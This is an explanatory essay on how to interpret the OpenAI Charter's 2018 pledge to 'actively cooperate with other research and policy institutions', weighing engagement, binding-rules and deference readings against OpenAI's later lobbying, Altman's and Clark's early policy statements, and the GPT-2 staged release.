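# What the OpenAI Charter's pledge to cooperate with policy institutions committed the company to

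## What is the OpenAI Charter and what does it say about cooperation?

The OpenAI Charter is a statement of principles, under 500 words long, that the artificial intelligence developer OpenAI published in April 2018. It describes how OpenAI would pursue its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, benefits all of humanity. Near the end, OpenAI promised to cooperate with "other research and policy institutions", and the promise was still on its website in June 2026.

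OpenAI began lobbying the US Congress in late 2023. Since then it has tried to shape many of the federal and state laws that would govern it, and it has opposed some of them. Whether that broke the Charter's promise to cooperate with policy institutions depends on how one reads the promise, which is worded loosely enough to allow quite different interpretations.

### OpenAI in April 2018 and since

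OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit. In its founding announcement, it said it aimed to build "value for everyone rather than shareholders" and expected to "freely collaborate with others across many institutions". When the Charter came out a little over two years later, OpenAI was still a research laboratory funded by donations. According to its 2018 tax return, reproduced in Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, it had a staff of 113 and an income of just under $50 million that year. Donations made up 99.9% of that income, according to ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, and $20 million of them came from a single pledge made the year before. OpenAI had no revenue from products or services. The achievements it reported for the year were a robot hand that could manipulate objects and a team of programs that beat strong human players at the video game Dota 2.

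OpenAI answered "No" to the question about lobbying on the same return. It had no registered lobbyists in Washington then or for the next five years. In June 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT, Politico Pro's *Companies leaping into AI lobbying fray* (2023) reported that OpenAI was still unregistered but planned to hire a chief congressional lobbyist. Bloomberg Law, based on federal disclosures, reported that OpenAI first lobbied Congress in the last quarter of that year. Chan Park, who had worked on congressional affairs at Microsoft, then registered as OpenAI's only in-house lobbyist, and the company hired the law firms DLA Piper and Akin Gump.

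The organisation that now lobbies is very different from the 2018 laboratory. Since October 2025 OpenAI's business has been a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, controlled by a nonprofit. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment in February 2026, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by December 2026 the company had 1.2 billion weekly users, annual revenue running at about $50 billion and a plan to list its shares in 2027. That revenue is about a thousand times what donors gave in 2018. OpenAI described its work in its 2018 return as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", but in December 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo that near-term revenue was now the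 measure that mattered most.

OpenAI's lobbying budget grew too, from a much lower base. The company spent $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $800,000 in the first half of 2024, according to *AI Lobby Expands*. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) put the figure at $1 million for the first quarter of 2026 alone. The half-year total reached $2.22 million, a company record, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cited the Financial Times. Google spent roughly $6.5 million, so OpenAI was still a modest spender for its industry. In the third quarter, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, nearly 60% more than a year earlier, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*.

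These sums measure how much the companies lobbied, but not whether they were trying to pass safety laws or defeat them. As the Project On Government Oversight also noted, AI companies differ on regulation and some favour more oversight.

### What OpenAI wrote

The Charter begins with OpenAI's mission and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI would try to build such systems itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else do so safely and for everyone's benefit. It had refined this strategy over two years, using comments from people inside and outside the organisation. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever said in The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) that in that time OpenAI had built a policy team from scratch and worked with other institutions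 to check that the principles felt right to them too. After the preamble, OpenAI commits itself to principles under four headings.

Under "Broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI commits to use any influence it gains over the deployment of AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. It also says that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" (an obligation to put someone else's interests ahead of one's own) and that it will work to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders.

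The Charter's "Long-term safety" section commits OpenAI to doing the research that would make AGI safe and to getting other developers to adopt it. OpenAI also worries that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for precautions, so it promises to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. This stop-and-assist clause is the best-known promise in the Charter. A typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

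Under "Technical leadership", OpenAI argues that it has to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence how AGI affects society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It expects AI to have broad effects before AGI arrives.

The Charter's last section, "Cooperative orientation", opens with the cooperation clause. The sentence begins with an unqualified promise, "We will actively cooperate with other research and policy institutions", and ends with an aspiration, "we seek to create a global community working together to address AGI's global challenges".

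The Charter's last two sentences give the only examples of what OpenAI had in mind. OpenAI commits to providing "public goods that help society navigate the path to AGI", meaning things that anyone may use freely. In 2018 that included publishing most of its AI research. OpenAI warned that it expected to publish less over time because of safety and security concerns, and that sharing "safety, policy, and standards research" would then matter more. The words "law", "regulation" and "government" do not appear in the Charter.

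OpenAI published a second statement of this kind in April 2026, *Our principles*, in which its chief executive set out five principles (Altman, 2026). It is more explicit than the Charter about the role of government. Altman wrote that democratic processes, and not just AI labs, should settle the key decisions about AI, and that he expected periods when OpenAI would have to "collaborate with governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" before taking its work further. OpenAI (2026) named the five principles as its guide in public policy when it published a policy agenda that June, but it left the Charter on its site.

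### The terms involved

OpenAI did not define "policy institution". The phrase clearly covers bodies that study public policy or advise on it, such as think tanks and university centres. It may also cover the bodies that make policy, meaning legislatures, ministries and regulators. Packt, a technology publisher, read it broadly in a summary of the new Charter, which described the fourth heading as "working with policy-makers and institutions". The difference matters because a promise to work only with think tanks would have little to do with lobbying.

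In its narrow sense, lobbying is the activity that US federal law requires people to disclose. *AI Lobby Expands* explains that organisations must file quarterly reports if they discuss specific laws or regulations with decision makers or their staff. A lobbying firm also has to register each client separately and name the individuals who will do the work. When Akin Gump registered to lobby for OpenAI, it listed its client as OpenAI OpCo, LLC, which is a different legal entity from the nonprofit that issued the Charter.

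In the wide sense, lobbying is any attempt to influence legislation or regulation, registered or not, including letters to governors, testimony and paid campaigns. This sense is more useful for judging a promise to cooperate, because a public letter can affect a bill as much as a private meeting can. By that standard, OpenAI was already lobbying in the month it published the Charter. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2018), OpenAI's strategy and communications director addressed a House subcommittee on 18 April 2018 about ethics, the workforce and the measurement of AI progress. OpenAI mentioned congressional testimony by Clark and Brockman in the same tax return on which it answered "No" to lobbying.

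Election spending is a related activity. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted over $180 million in donations to industry-affiliated political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. The donors included OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as individuals such as Altman, Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. That total can't simply be attributed to OpenAI, because an executive's own donation is not automatically an act of the company.

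The OpenAI Charter is a voluntary commitment, meaning that the company can drop it without breaking the law. AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, files it as the act of a private-sector company. A binding rule, by contrast, is one that a public authority can enforce, for instance with fines. OpenAI's policy agenda includes both kinds. OpenAI backs California's SB 53, a state law that requires developers of the most advanced models to report publicly on catastrophic risks and penalizes those that fail in their duties. It also has voluntary agreements with the UK AI Security Institute and with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests advanced models. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI signed, falls somewhere between the two, since signing is optional but the AI Act behind it is law.

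In the United States, both Congress and the state legislatures can pass laws on AI. Federal law prevails where the two conflict, and Congress can also displace state laws on a subject altogether, which lawyers call preemption. In its agenda, OpenAI supports state safety laws as a path to a national one, and supports preempting state laws on the same risks once "a comprehensive federal framework" is in place. Preemption can leave AI companies with stricter or weaker rules than before. If Congress blocked the state laws without replacing them, companies would face no rules on the subject.

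### Three readings of the clause

On the engagement reading, OpenAI promised to work with policy institutions openly and in good faith, whatever position it takes on a particular law. On the binding-rules reading, it promised to support legally binding rules on the risks it named in the Charter, or at least not to work against them. On the deference reading, it promised to accept the judgement of legitimate public authorities over its own.

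Suppose a state legislature is considering a bill that would make AI developers publish safety plans and fine them for departing from those plans. OpenAI's staff meet the sponsor, answer every question, and then send a signed, public letter asking legislators to vote no. Under the engagement reading, this is consistent with the pledge, since one can cooperate with people and still disagree with them. Under the binding-rules reading, the letter looks like a breach, because OpenAI has worked against an enforceable rule on a danger it had itself described. OpenAI would have to justify the letter, perhaps by arguing that it was backing a stronger federal rule. Under the deference reading, the letter is harder to judge because the legislature has not yet decided anything, so there may be no judgement to defer to. OpenAI's conduct after the vote could matter more than the letter.

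The readings can't be ranked from lenient to strict, though. Suppose OpenAI supported the bill through a campaign group that concealed where its money came from. Someone who holds the binding-rules reading would have little to object to, but someone who holds the engagement reading would object to the concealment.

A campaign for preemption is harder to judge than a letter or a front group. It is an attempt to remove state laws that have legal force, and may also be an attempt to create a federal law with more force. On the binding-rules reading, whether the campaign is consistent with the pledge depends on what Congress would put in place of the state laws, and on whether OpenAI pressed for that replacement as hard as it pressed for preemption.

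## What do the words of the clause require?

OpenAI's promise to cooperate with policy institutions is ten words long. OpenAI defined none of those words, but they still make some interpretations much more plausible than others.

### The wording

"Actively" is the easiest word to interpret. It means OpenAI would have to approach policy institutions itself and offer them what it knows. Answering only when a committee wrote to it would still be cooperation, but it wouldn't be active.

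"Cooperate" is harder to interpret, but joint work is a more natural sense here than deference. Merriam-Webster's *cooperate* defines the verb as acting with others, "together or in compliance", and gives the example of someone who refused to cooperate with the police. Wordsmyth's *cooperate* separates working with others for a common purpose from acting in accordance with another's direction, and lists "acquiesce" and "comply" as similar words for the second sense. This is the best support a dictionary offers for the deference reading. But people usually mean compliance when the other party already has authority, as the police have over a witness. Nations that cooperate in a relief effort don't obey one another. OpenAI also used a single verb for research institutions and policy institutions, and it can't have meant to take orders from other laboratories.

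OpenAI staff used "cooperate" in a more technical way the following year. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, wrote about companies that might neglect safety because they are racing one another. They say companies cooperate when each develops AI responsibly on the understanding that the others will too. They treat regulation separately, as an outside source of incentives alongside market forces and liability law. This counts against reading the clause as including a promise about laws, but only slightly, because the paper is about cooperation between companies, and one of the strategies it recommends is to open up AI development to "appropriate oversight".

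The word "other" in "other research and policy institutions" seems to mean that OpenAI counted itself among them. That suggests peers more than regulators, since OpenAI had no power to regulate anyone. But "other" could also apply only to "research". OpenAI would then be a research institution promising to cooperate with fellow research institutions and also with policy institutions, a group it did not belong to. On that reading, "other" gives no reason to exclude a ministry or a legislature.

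The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), published the year before the Charter and signed by more than a thousand AI researchers, contain a close parallel to the pledge. They say that teams developing AI "should actively cooperate" to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. A separate principle asks only for "constructive and healthy exchange" between researchers and policy-makers. The Charter uses the stronger verb for both research and policy institutions. Even if OpenAI borrowed the wording from Asilomar, the parallel doesn't show whether it was raising the standard for policy-makers or leaving them out.

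The words "seek to create" promise only an attempt at a global community. UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute that drafts model rules for private law, calls this kind of contractual promise a duty of best efforts, as distinct from a duty to achieve a specific result. OpenAI would break its promise only if it never seriously tried to form such a community.

The stop-and-assist clause is much more precise than the cooperation clause. OpenAI named the event that would trigger it, what it would then do and a sample probability. It left details to later agreements, and "value-aligned" is open to argument, but an outsider can at least describe the facts that would oblige OpenAI to act. The cooperation clause specifies no event, act or threshold. Because it is unconditional, it has applied since the day OpenAI published the Charter, while the stop-and-assist clause may never be triggered. The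 looser wording doesn't show that OpenAI meant the cooperation clause less seriously, because the words "we commit to the following principles" introduce all four headings.

A promise to "actively cooperate" is so vague that a company can cite almost any meeting as proof of keeping it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examined 16 companies' pledges to the US government, found some of the pledges vague in intent (such as "protect children") and recommended clearer wording. Its authors sometimes disagreed with companies that said their conduct satisfied a pledge.

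### What the Charter leaves out

The Charter uses general terms for everyone and doesn't mention governments, laws, universities, think tanks or companies. If regulators were excluded from the clause because they aren't mentioned, universities would be excluded too, and nobody reads the clause that way.

The clause's omissions are better evidence of what OpenAI promised to do than of whom it promised to cooperate with. A statement this short needn't list every kind of policy institution, but it would be odd to promise support for legislation without mentioning legislation.

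UNIDROIT's *Chapter 4*, which sets out rules for interpreting contracts, fills gaps of this kind with a term that suits the parties' intention, the purpose of the contract, good faith and reasonableness. In one example, a franchise agreement bars the franchisee from running a similar business for a year after the agreement ends, without specifying where. UNIDROIT would limit the ban to the territory where the franchisee had used the franchise. This is a modest addition that makes an existing promise workable. By analogy, one could easily add to OpenAI's clause that the cooperation must be honest, but a duty to back particular laws would be a much larger addition.

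The word "policy" occurs twice more in the Charter. At the end, OpenAI lists policy research among the things it expects to share, which suits an audience of think tanks and academics. Earlier, OpenAI describes policy and safety advocacy "alone" as "insufficient", which implies that it expected to do some advocacy. That is hard to reconcile with a promise never to try to influence policy. Because OpenAI paired policy with safety there, a reader could fairly expect its advocacy to be for safety. OpenAI could still oppose a particular safety law if it sincerely believed the law would make things worse.

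### The textual case for and against each reading

The engagement reading fits the verb best. It is consistent with OpenAI's expectation of doing advocacy, and the examples that follow the clause, publishing and sharing research, are forms of engagement. Its weakness is that it could require almost nothing. If a company could satisfy the clause by taking meetings and ignoring what it heard, "actively" and "working together" would add nothing. Under UNIDROIT's rule, when terms are unclear, an interpretation that gives all of them some effect is preferred. The engagement reading therefore has to include initiative and good faith.

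The case for the binding-rules reading comes mostly from the rest of the Charter, especially OpenAI's worry about a race without precautions. Askell and colleagues later explained that a company can't easily fix that alone, because careful development takes time and money, and a company that slows down may lose the advantage of being first. They described safety regulation and product liability law as ways to correct this kind of market failure. It would be strange to promise to work with policy institutions on AGI's challenges and then work against the rules that would help most with one of them. But the clause doesn't mention rules, and OpenAI had already offered its own remedy for the race in the stop-and-assist clause, which relies on a private agreement between developers and needs no legislation.

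Defenders of the deference reading can point to the compliance sense of "cooperate" and to OpenAI's "fiduciary duty" to humanity. A fiduciary should not judge its own conduct, and an elected government has a better claim than a company to represent the people affected. But the word "other" suggests that OpenAI and the institutions are equals, and OpenAI wanted to be at the cutting edge so that it could influence how AGI affects society. A weaker version, which only requires OpenAI to accept decisions once authorities have made them, avoids most of these objections but adds little to OpenAI's existing duty to obey the law. It would matter mainly where an authority asks for something it can't compel.

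On the narrowest reading, "policy institutions" covers only think tanks and similar bodies, and OpenAI could oppose any law it liked. The word "other" and the Asilomar parallel support this reading. But "policy institution" ordinarily can also mean a body that makes policy, and it is hard to see how a "global community" could deal with AGI's challenges without any governments in it. Even on the narrowest reading, the pledge would have some bearing on lobbying, because a company that tried to silence a think tank for supporting a bill would break its promise to the think tank.

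### Ways to interpret a vague promise

Engagement is the most natural reading of the text alone, but a determined reader could defend any of the others. Lawyers and philosophers have devised several methods for interpreting vague contracts, treaties and promises between individuals. These methods apply to the Charter only by analogy.

One way to interpret the clause is to ask what the speaker intended. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, held that keeping faith means meeting the expectations one has intentionally raised in others. If a man says he intends to avoid alcohol for a year but drinks after a week, people find him ridiculous at worst, whereas if he had pledged to avoid it, they would blame him as untrustworthy. For one-sided statements, UNIDROIT gives effect to the speaker's intention only if the other party knew of it or could not have been unaware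 of it. What OpenAI's leaders told people therefore matters more than what they privately meant by the clause. In the month the Charter was published, Clark asked Congress for "strong channels for dialogue" between policy-makers and researchers, which favours the engagement reading.

If the speaker's intention was not plain to the audience, the UNIDROIT test is what a reasonable person in the audience's position would have understood. The similar American rule, which Open Casebook's *Interpretation* reproduces from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, holds a party to the other side's meaning if that party had reason to know of it and the other side had no reason to suspect a different one. Under either rule, the narrowest reading is hard to sustain. Clark supplied the Charter to a House subcommittee with his testimony and told its members that it governed how OpenAI approached its mission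 "and the broader community". A legislator who received it that way could reasonably think the policy institutions included legislatures. Packt read the clause as covering policy-makers without any such prompting. But neither the legislator nor Packt had much reason to expect OpenAI to support future bills.

Sidgwick was less confident about promises to a whole community, because people use the same words with different degrees of strictness. He could not say whether the promiser must keep to the most common meaning or may choose among the possible ones. But he was thinking of people who had to recite a fixed form of words to obtain an office. OpenAI wrote its own words and could have explained them at any time, so it has less excuse for choosing the most convenient meaning.

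Philosophers also disagree about what an audience has to do before a promise binds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), T. M. Scanlon thinks it is enough that the promiser deliberately gave people an assurance they wanted. Judith Jarvis Thomson requires more. In her view, a promiser invites people to plan around the promise, and breaking it wrongs them only if they lose something as a result. A policy institute that shared unpublished work with OpenAI because of the clause would then have grounds to complain if OpenAI shut it out, but a legislature that had never looked at the Charter would not.

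Later conduct is also evidence of what a promise meant, and OpenAI's own statements again favour engagement. OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* says the company engages with governments partly to "shape policies that advance our mission". Its *Public policy* lists direct lobbying next to government partnerships as a way of advancing its priorities. *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) goes further. It accepts that governments, the public and others should shape the future of AI, and not any one company, which is a step towards deference, and that AI companies have a responsibility to be clear about how they advocate for their positions.

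These statements deserve limited weight because they came about eight years after the promise, from the party that gains if the promise requires little. Sidgwick described how people with strong incentives to strain a pledge's meaning can gradually weaken it, until the community regards it as a mere formality. He thought the promiser may rely on the new understanding once everyone shares it, but that the obligation is hard to determine while some people still take the words in their original, strict sense.

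A last method is to interpret unclear words against whoever wrote them. UNIDROIT reasons that the drafter should bear the risk of being unclear, especially if the other side had no chance to negotiate. Horton adds in *Flipping the Script* that the rule counteracts firms' powerful incentives to use ambiguity strategically. Horton was writing about mass-produced contracts, but the point also applies to a public pledge, which may attract staff and goodwill because people read different things into it. The rule seems to favour one of the more demanding readings of the Charter.

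A rule in international law points to a narrower reading. The International Law Commission's *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006) hold that a state's public declaration creates obligations only if it is "clear and specific", and that doubts about its scope should be resolved by reading it narrowly. The commission, a United Nations body, drew on judgments about France's statements in 1974 that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The commission urges particular caution when a declaration has no specific addressee, and the Charter has none. "Actively cooperate" is also much less specific than a promise to stop atmospheric tests. On this approach, OpenAI promised at most to engage with policy institutions.

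Neither rule fits a company's charter exactly. The restrictive rule protects a state's freedom of action, and a company has a weaker claim to that protection. The rule against the drafter has a limit, as one of UNIDROIT's illustrations shows. A contractor drafts a clause accepting liability for damage that its employees negligently cause. One of them plays with the customer's equipment after hours and breaks it, and the contractor argues that the clause covers only accidents at work. Interpreting the clause against the contractor makes it pay, which widens a duty it had plainly accepted but doesn't create a different one. Similarly, the rule is a good reason to count regulators and legislatures among OpenAI's "policy institutions", but it gives little support for reading "cooperate with" as "support the laws of".

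### Three tests for breach

To judge actual lobbying, each reading needs a test that a company could fail.

On the engagement reading, OpenAI breaks the promise if it shuts out, deceives or obstructs policy institutions. Misleading a committee about what a bill would cost or using a front group to hide its involvement is a breach, but openly opposing a bill is not. Because OpenAI promised to cooperate actively, withholding important safety information that legislators didn't know to ask for could also be a breach.

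On the binding-rules reading, OpenAI breaks the promise if it works to defeat or weaken a legally binding safety rule without backing a comparable one. A safety rule is one that addresses a danger OpenAI named in the Charter, such as AI that harms humanity or a development race without precautions, so a copyright bill would not count. Asking legislators to correct a drafting error doesn't weaken a rule, but asking them to raise a threshold high enough to exempt the company does. An alternative is comparable if it addresses the same danger, covers the same developers and gives some authority the power to enforce it. The company must also make a serious effort to get the alternative adopted, because otherwise it could oppose any bill and keep the promise just by saying it would prefer a better one.

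The deference reading needs a weak and a strong version of the test. Under the weak version, OpenAI breaks the promise if it refuses to accept a legitimate authority's decision. Under the strong version, it breaks the promise if it tries to influence the decision at all, though it may still answer the authority's questions.

### An invented example: the audit bill

A state senator introduces a bill that would require developers of the most capable AI models to hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the findings and correct any serious fault. A developer that ignored a serious fault could be fined up to $10 million. A company, which has made the same promise as OpenAI, publishes a letter against the bill, and its lobbyists ask senators to vote no. The company also backs a federal bill that would have developers check their own models and send the results to an agency.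 The federal bill has no fines and would override state audit laws.

If the promise covers only think tanks and research institutes, the company has not broken it, because it had no duty to cooperate with the state senate. The company also passes the engagement test so far, because it signed its letter and made its case openly. It would fail if it claimed in the letter that an audit would cost $5 million when its own estimate was $500,000.

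The company fails the binding-rules test because it is trying to defeat an enforceable audit, and self-checking without fines is not comparable. A developer normally sells the same model across the country, so an audit that one state requires would already benefit people in the others. This undercuts the company's best defence, which is that a weak rule in fifty states may do more good than a strong rule in one, though that defence would be persuasive for some laws. If the federal bill had included independent audits and fines, the company would have passed, even while opposing the state bill just as hard.

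Under the weak deference test, nothing the company has done before the vote can be a breach. If the governor signs the bill, the company meets the test by hiring an auditor and publishing the summary, and fails it by refusing to hire one. It can probably keep asking Congress to displace the law, because Congress is a legitimate authority too. Under the strong version, the company was in breach as soon as it asked a senator to vote no. Asking the senator to vote yes or to double the fines would also have been a breach.

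A more cautious company might leave the state bill alone and put all its effort into the federal one. If it was candid about its aims, it would pass the engagement test, but it would still fail the binding-rules test, because the federal bill would remove the state's audits without an enforceable replacement.

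## What did OpenAI say and do about policy when the clause was new?

Before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman, a co-founder and now its chief executive, publicly called for governments to regulate advanced AI. But by April 2018, when OpenAI promised to cooperate with policy institutions, its staff were asking governments for milder steps: more conversation with researchers, shared ethical norms and better measurement of AI progress. Most of the evidence from 2015 to 2020 fits the engagement reading, though some of Altman's early statements go well beyond it.

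### Altman's early support for regulation

Altman argued in an early 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, that the US government and all others should regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence. He thought the United States would need a new agency for this, because the technology industry no longer trusted the government. He proposed that companies periodically show regulators what their systems could do, though not how they had built them. Beyond a certain stage of development, the law might require companies to work only on computers cut off from any network, or to let outsiders review parts of their code. If software could improve itself, a person might have to approve each round of improvement. Altman also wanted public funding for groups that complied, especially those doing safety research.

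Altman expected these rules to work partly through financing, since most venture investors and large companies don't want to break major laws. He thought a little regulation was unlikely to cancel out the head start of US companies, in reply to people who worried that it would let another country build superhuman AI first. He wrote that technology often had too much regulation, but he made an exception for dangers to the survival of humanity.

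In private Altman was more emphatic. In May 2015 he emailed Elon Musk, later his co-chair at OpenAI, to suggest a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. "Obviously we'd comply with/aggressively support all regulation," he added. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman*, a collection drawn mainly from the two men's later lawsuit. A month later Altman proposed releasing a public "regulation letter" once the project was under way, with a message about the constraints he thought the world needed for safety, and Musk agreed.

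"Aggressively support all regulation" is a broader commitment than even the binding-rules reading requires, since that reading covers only rules on the dangers OpenAI named in the Charter. But it was one line in a private email to a potential backer, three years before the Charter, so outsiders couldn't have relied on it. The blog post is better evidence because it was public. A legislator who had read it could reasonably have expected a laboratory co-chaired by Altman to welcome the kind of rules he described. But he was writing on his own behalf, about a technology he thought was probably decades away. He didn't make a similar case to the US Senate on OpenAI's behalf until 2023.

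OpenAI left regulation out of its founding announcement, which didn't mention government (OpenAI, 2015). Its promise to collaborate "across many institutions" came right after promises about publishing research and sharing patents, and in the same sentence OpenAI said it expected to work with companies. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, had told Musk during the drafting that the message mostly needed to appeal to researchers, especially those OpenAI wanted to hire. He hoped OpenAI would enter the field as "a neutral group, looking to collaborate widely".

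In 2015, OpenAI's promise of collaboration was about research, and Altman called for regulation separately, on his blog. In the Charter, OpenAI extended the promise to policy institutions but didn't adopt Altman's call for regulation. This counts against the binding-rules reading, because Altman had already asked for regulation in plain words and was still one of OpenAI's leaders when it chose vaguer ones for the Charter.

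### What Clark asked Congress for

Clark gave his House testimony nine days after OpenAI published the Charter. Besides the channels for dialogue, he wanted researchers, companies and policy-makers to develop ethical norms for AI together. He gave the example of deepfakes, which people were using to put celebrities' faces into pornographic films and could as easily use against politicians. He hoped norms would make developers think twice before releasing something easy to misuse. He said norms would also make later regulation easier, because conventions the community had already agreed on could become "templates for law".

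Clark doubted that traditional regulation would work against misuse. The technology that finds tumours in X-rays can also pick out individuals for surveillance. It is software, so it spreads easily and runs on ordinary computers, and people all over the world develop it. He thought norms had already worked against bias in AI systems. Researchers had exposed biases, and the companies running the systems had usually made substantive changes. Clark praised this as a set of checks and balances "without the need for hard laws". If more people took part in such work, he said, the country could get ahead of the more obvious problems and avoid "reactive regulation".

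Clark did ask the government to spend more on doctoral fellowships and retraining, and to get better at measuring AI. Companies developing self-driving cars kept their performance figures secret, and there was little information about where governments and businesses were using AI. He suggested putting one agency in charge of measurement, perhaps the National Institute of Standards and Technology. He also raised the idea of reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which had produced more than 700 reports for the government between 1972 and 1995. He told the subcommittee that, however well-meaning he and the other witnesses were, its members would get the most correct view by learning about the subject themselves.

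Clark's testimony is good evidence for the engagement reading. He recommended regular dialogue with congressional staff and federal agencies, and offered to organise a workshop in Washington so that researchers could hear what worried people there. The testimony also suggests that engagement includes sharing information, because a company can't consistently urge legislators to find things out for themselves while withholding what they would need to know.

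The testimony gives some support to the binding-rules reading, but less. Clark asked for no law restricting AI developers, and he treated regulation after the fact as something to avoid. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI would have opposed binding rules, because he was addressing a general hearing on AI policy and had no particular safety bill to support or reject. He also expected some norms to become law eventually. If OpenAI helped establish a norm, followed it and then fought a bill that made it compulsory, it would be working against the process Clark had described. That wouldn't be true if it fought a bill full of requirements that developers had never accepted.

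Clark treated the Charter as part of this process. He said another norm worth creating was for companies to commit publicly to standards that fit the technology's impact, and he attached the Charter as OpenAI's own commitment. By that logic, the Charter's promises could become legislation too.

Clark said little to support reading the pledge as a commitment to defer to policy institutions. He wanted the government to take a more active part in discussing norms and to bring the other participants together. He didn't suggest that OpenAI should accept whatever the government concluded.

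### The advice on malicious uses of AI

Clark had helped write much of this advice two months earlier in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 others from universities, think tanks, companies and OpenAI. Another contributor was Dario Amodei, who worked on safety at OpenAI and now runs its rival Anthropic. The report covered how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse existing or near-future AI, for example to automate hacking or turn cleaning robots into bombs.

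Brundage and colleagues' main recommendation to policy-makers was to work closely with technical researchers to investigate and prevent such misuse. They also cautioned governments against impeding research unless the benefits justified it. They asked researchers to let the risk of misuse influence what they worked on, and to contact the relevant people when they could foresee a harmful application. They wanted both groups to learn from fields such as computer security, which had longer experience of discoveries that help both attackers and defenders, and to bring a wider range of people into the discussion.

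The cooperation clause looks like OpenAI's side of this arrangement. In February its staff had asked policy-makers to work closely with researchers, and in April OpenAI promised to actively cooperate with policy institutions. If the request and the promise are connected, "policy institutions" must include governments, because Brundage and colleagues were addressing governments among others, and "cooperate" most naturally means working together. The report offers less support for the idea that OpenAI was promising to back particular laws. Brundage and colleagues wanted technically informed policy, and a researcher could help inform it by telling a legislator that a bill was a mistake.

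### Why companies might cooperate on safety

OpenAI researchers' most developed account of cooperation in this period is a 2019 paper by Amanda Askell, Brundage (who had since joined OpenAI) and Gillian Hadfield. They asked how AI companies could avoid neglecting safety under competitive pressure. In many industries, customers avoid dangerous products, courts make manufacturers pay for harm, and regulators set minimum standards. Askell and colleagues feared that these pressures would all work less well for AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe an AI system is, and some of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. Regulators may know less than the companies do and struggle to keep up with a fast-moving technology.

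An example with invented numbers shows the problem. Two companies can each develop AI carefully or hastily. Each gains 3 if both are careful and 1 if both are hasty. If only one is hasty, it gains 4 by reaching the market first, and the careful one gains nothing. If the other company will be careful with probability *p*, a company gains an average of 3*p* by being careful and 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, by being hasty. Haste always gains it 1 more, even though both companies would do better if both were careful than if both were hasty.

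A regulator could solve this with a fine of 2 for haste, if it caught every offender. Haste would then be worth 3*p* − 1, which is always less than care. But if the regulator caught only one hasty company in four, the average fine would be just 0.5, and haste would still be worth more. Cooperation could help. If the companies also shared safety research, so that each gained 4 when both were careful, care would be worth 4*p* and haste 3*p* + 0.5. A company would then do better to be careful if it thought the other was more likely than not to be careful too.

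At that point the outcome depends on trust, one of five factors that Askell and colleagues say help cooperation. Companies are also more likely to cooperate if they gain more from everyone being careful, lose less when they are careful and a rival is not, gain less from being careless when a rival is careful, and suffer more when nobody is careful. Some of the paper's strategies follow from these factors. For instance, companies could do safety research together and correct the exaggerated belief that AI development is a race only one of them can win, both of which would make it less attractive to cut corners.

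Askell and colleagues therefore saw cooperation and regulation as complements. On their argument, a careful company has a reason to want enforceable rules, because rules that bind its competitors make its caution less of a competitive disadvantage. This is probably the best support for the binding-rules reading in anything OpenAI's staff wrote at the time. But it concerns the purpose of cooperation more than the meaning of the clause, and a reason to support good rules isn't a promise to support them. That reason also depends on the quality of the rule. In the example, a fine that violators almost never face changes very little, and a company could oppose it in good faith.

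OpenAI did see rules of some kind as part of its policy work. In a draft announcement he sent Musk in March 2019, included in *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman*, Altman listed policy as one of OpenAI's three main areas of work, along with capabilities and safety. He described the purpose of the policy work as "ensuring appropriate governance for such systems". Governance can mean laws, voluntary standards or a company's internal controls, so the phrase is about as open to interpretation as the clause.

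### GPT-2 and its partner institutions

OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 shows what it meant by cooperation in practice. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text, but released only a version about a twelfth of the full size. It feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam, and it cited the Charter's warning that safety and security concerns would reduce OpenAI's publishing. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

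During those months OpenAI gave four outside teams access to the full model before releasing it to the public. Researchers at Cornell University tested how believable people found its writing. A centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use it, and teams at the University of Texas at Austin and the University of Oregon studied how to detect its output and what biases it had. In the Cornell survey, the full model's text scored an average of 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the next largest version. OpenAI said this small difference made it more inclined to release the full model, and that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

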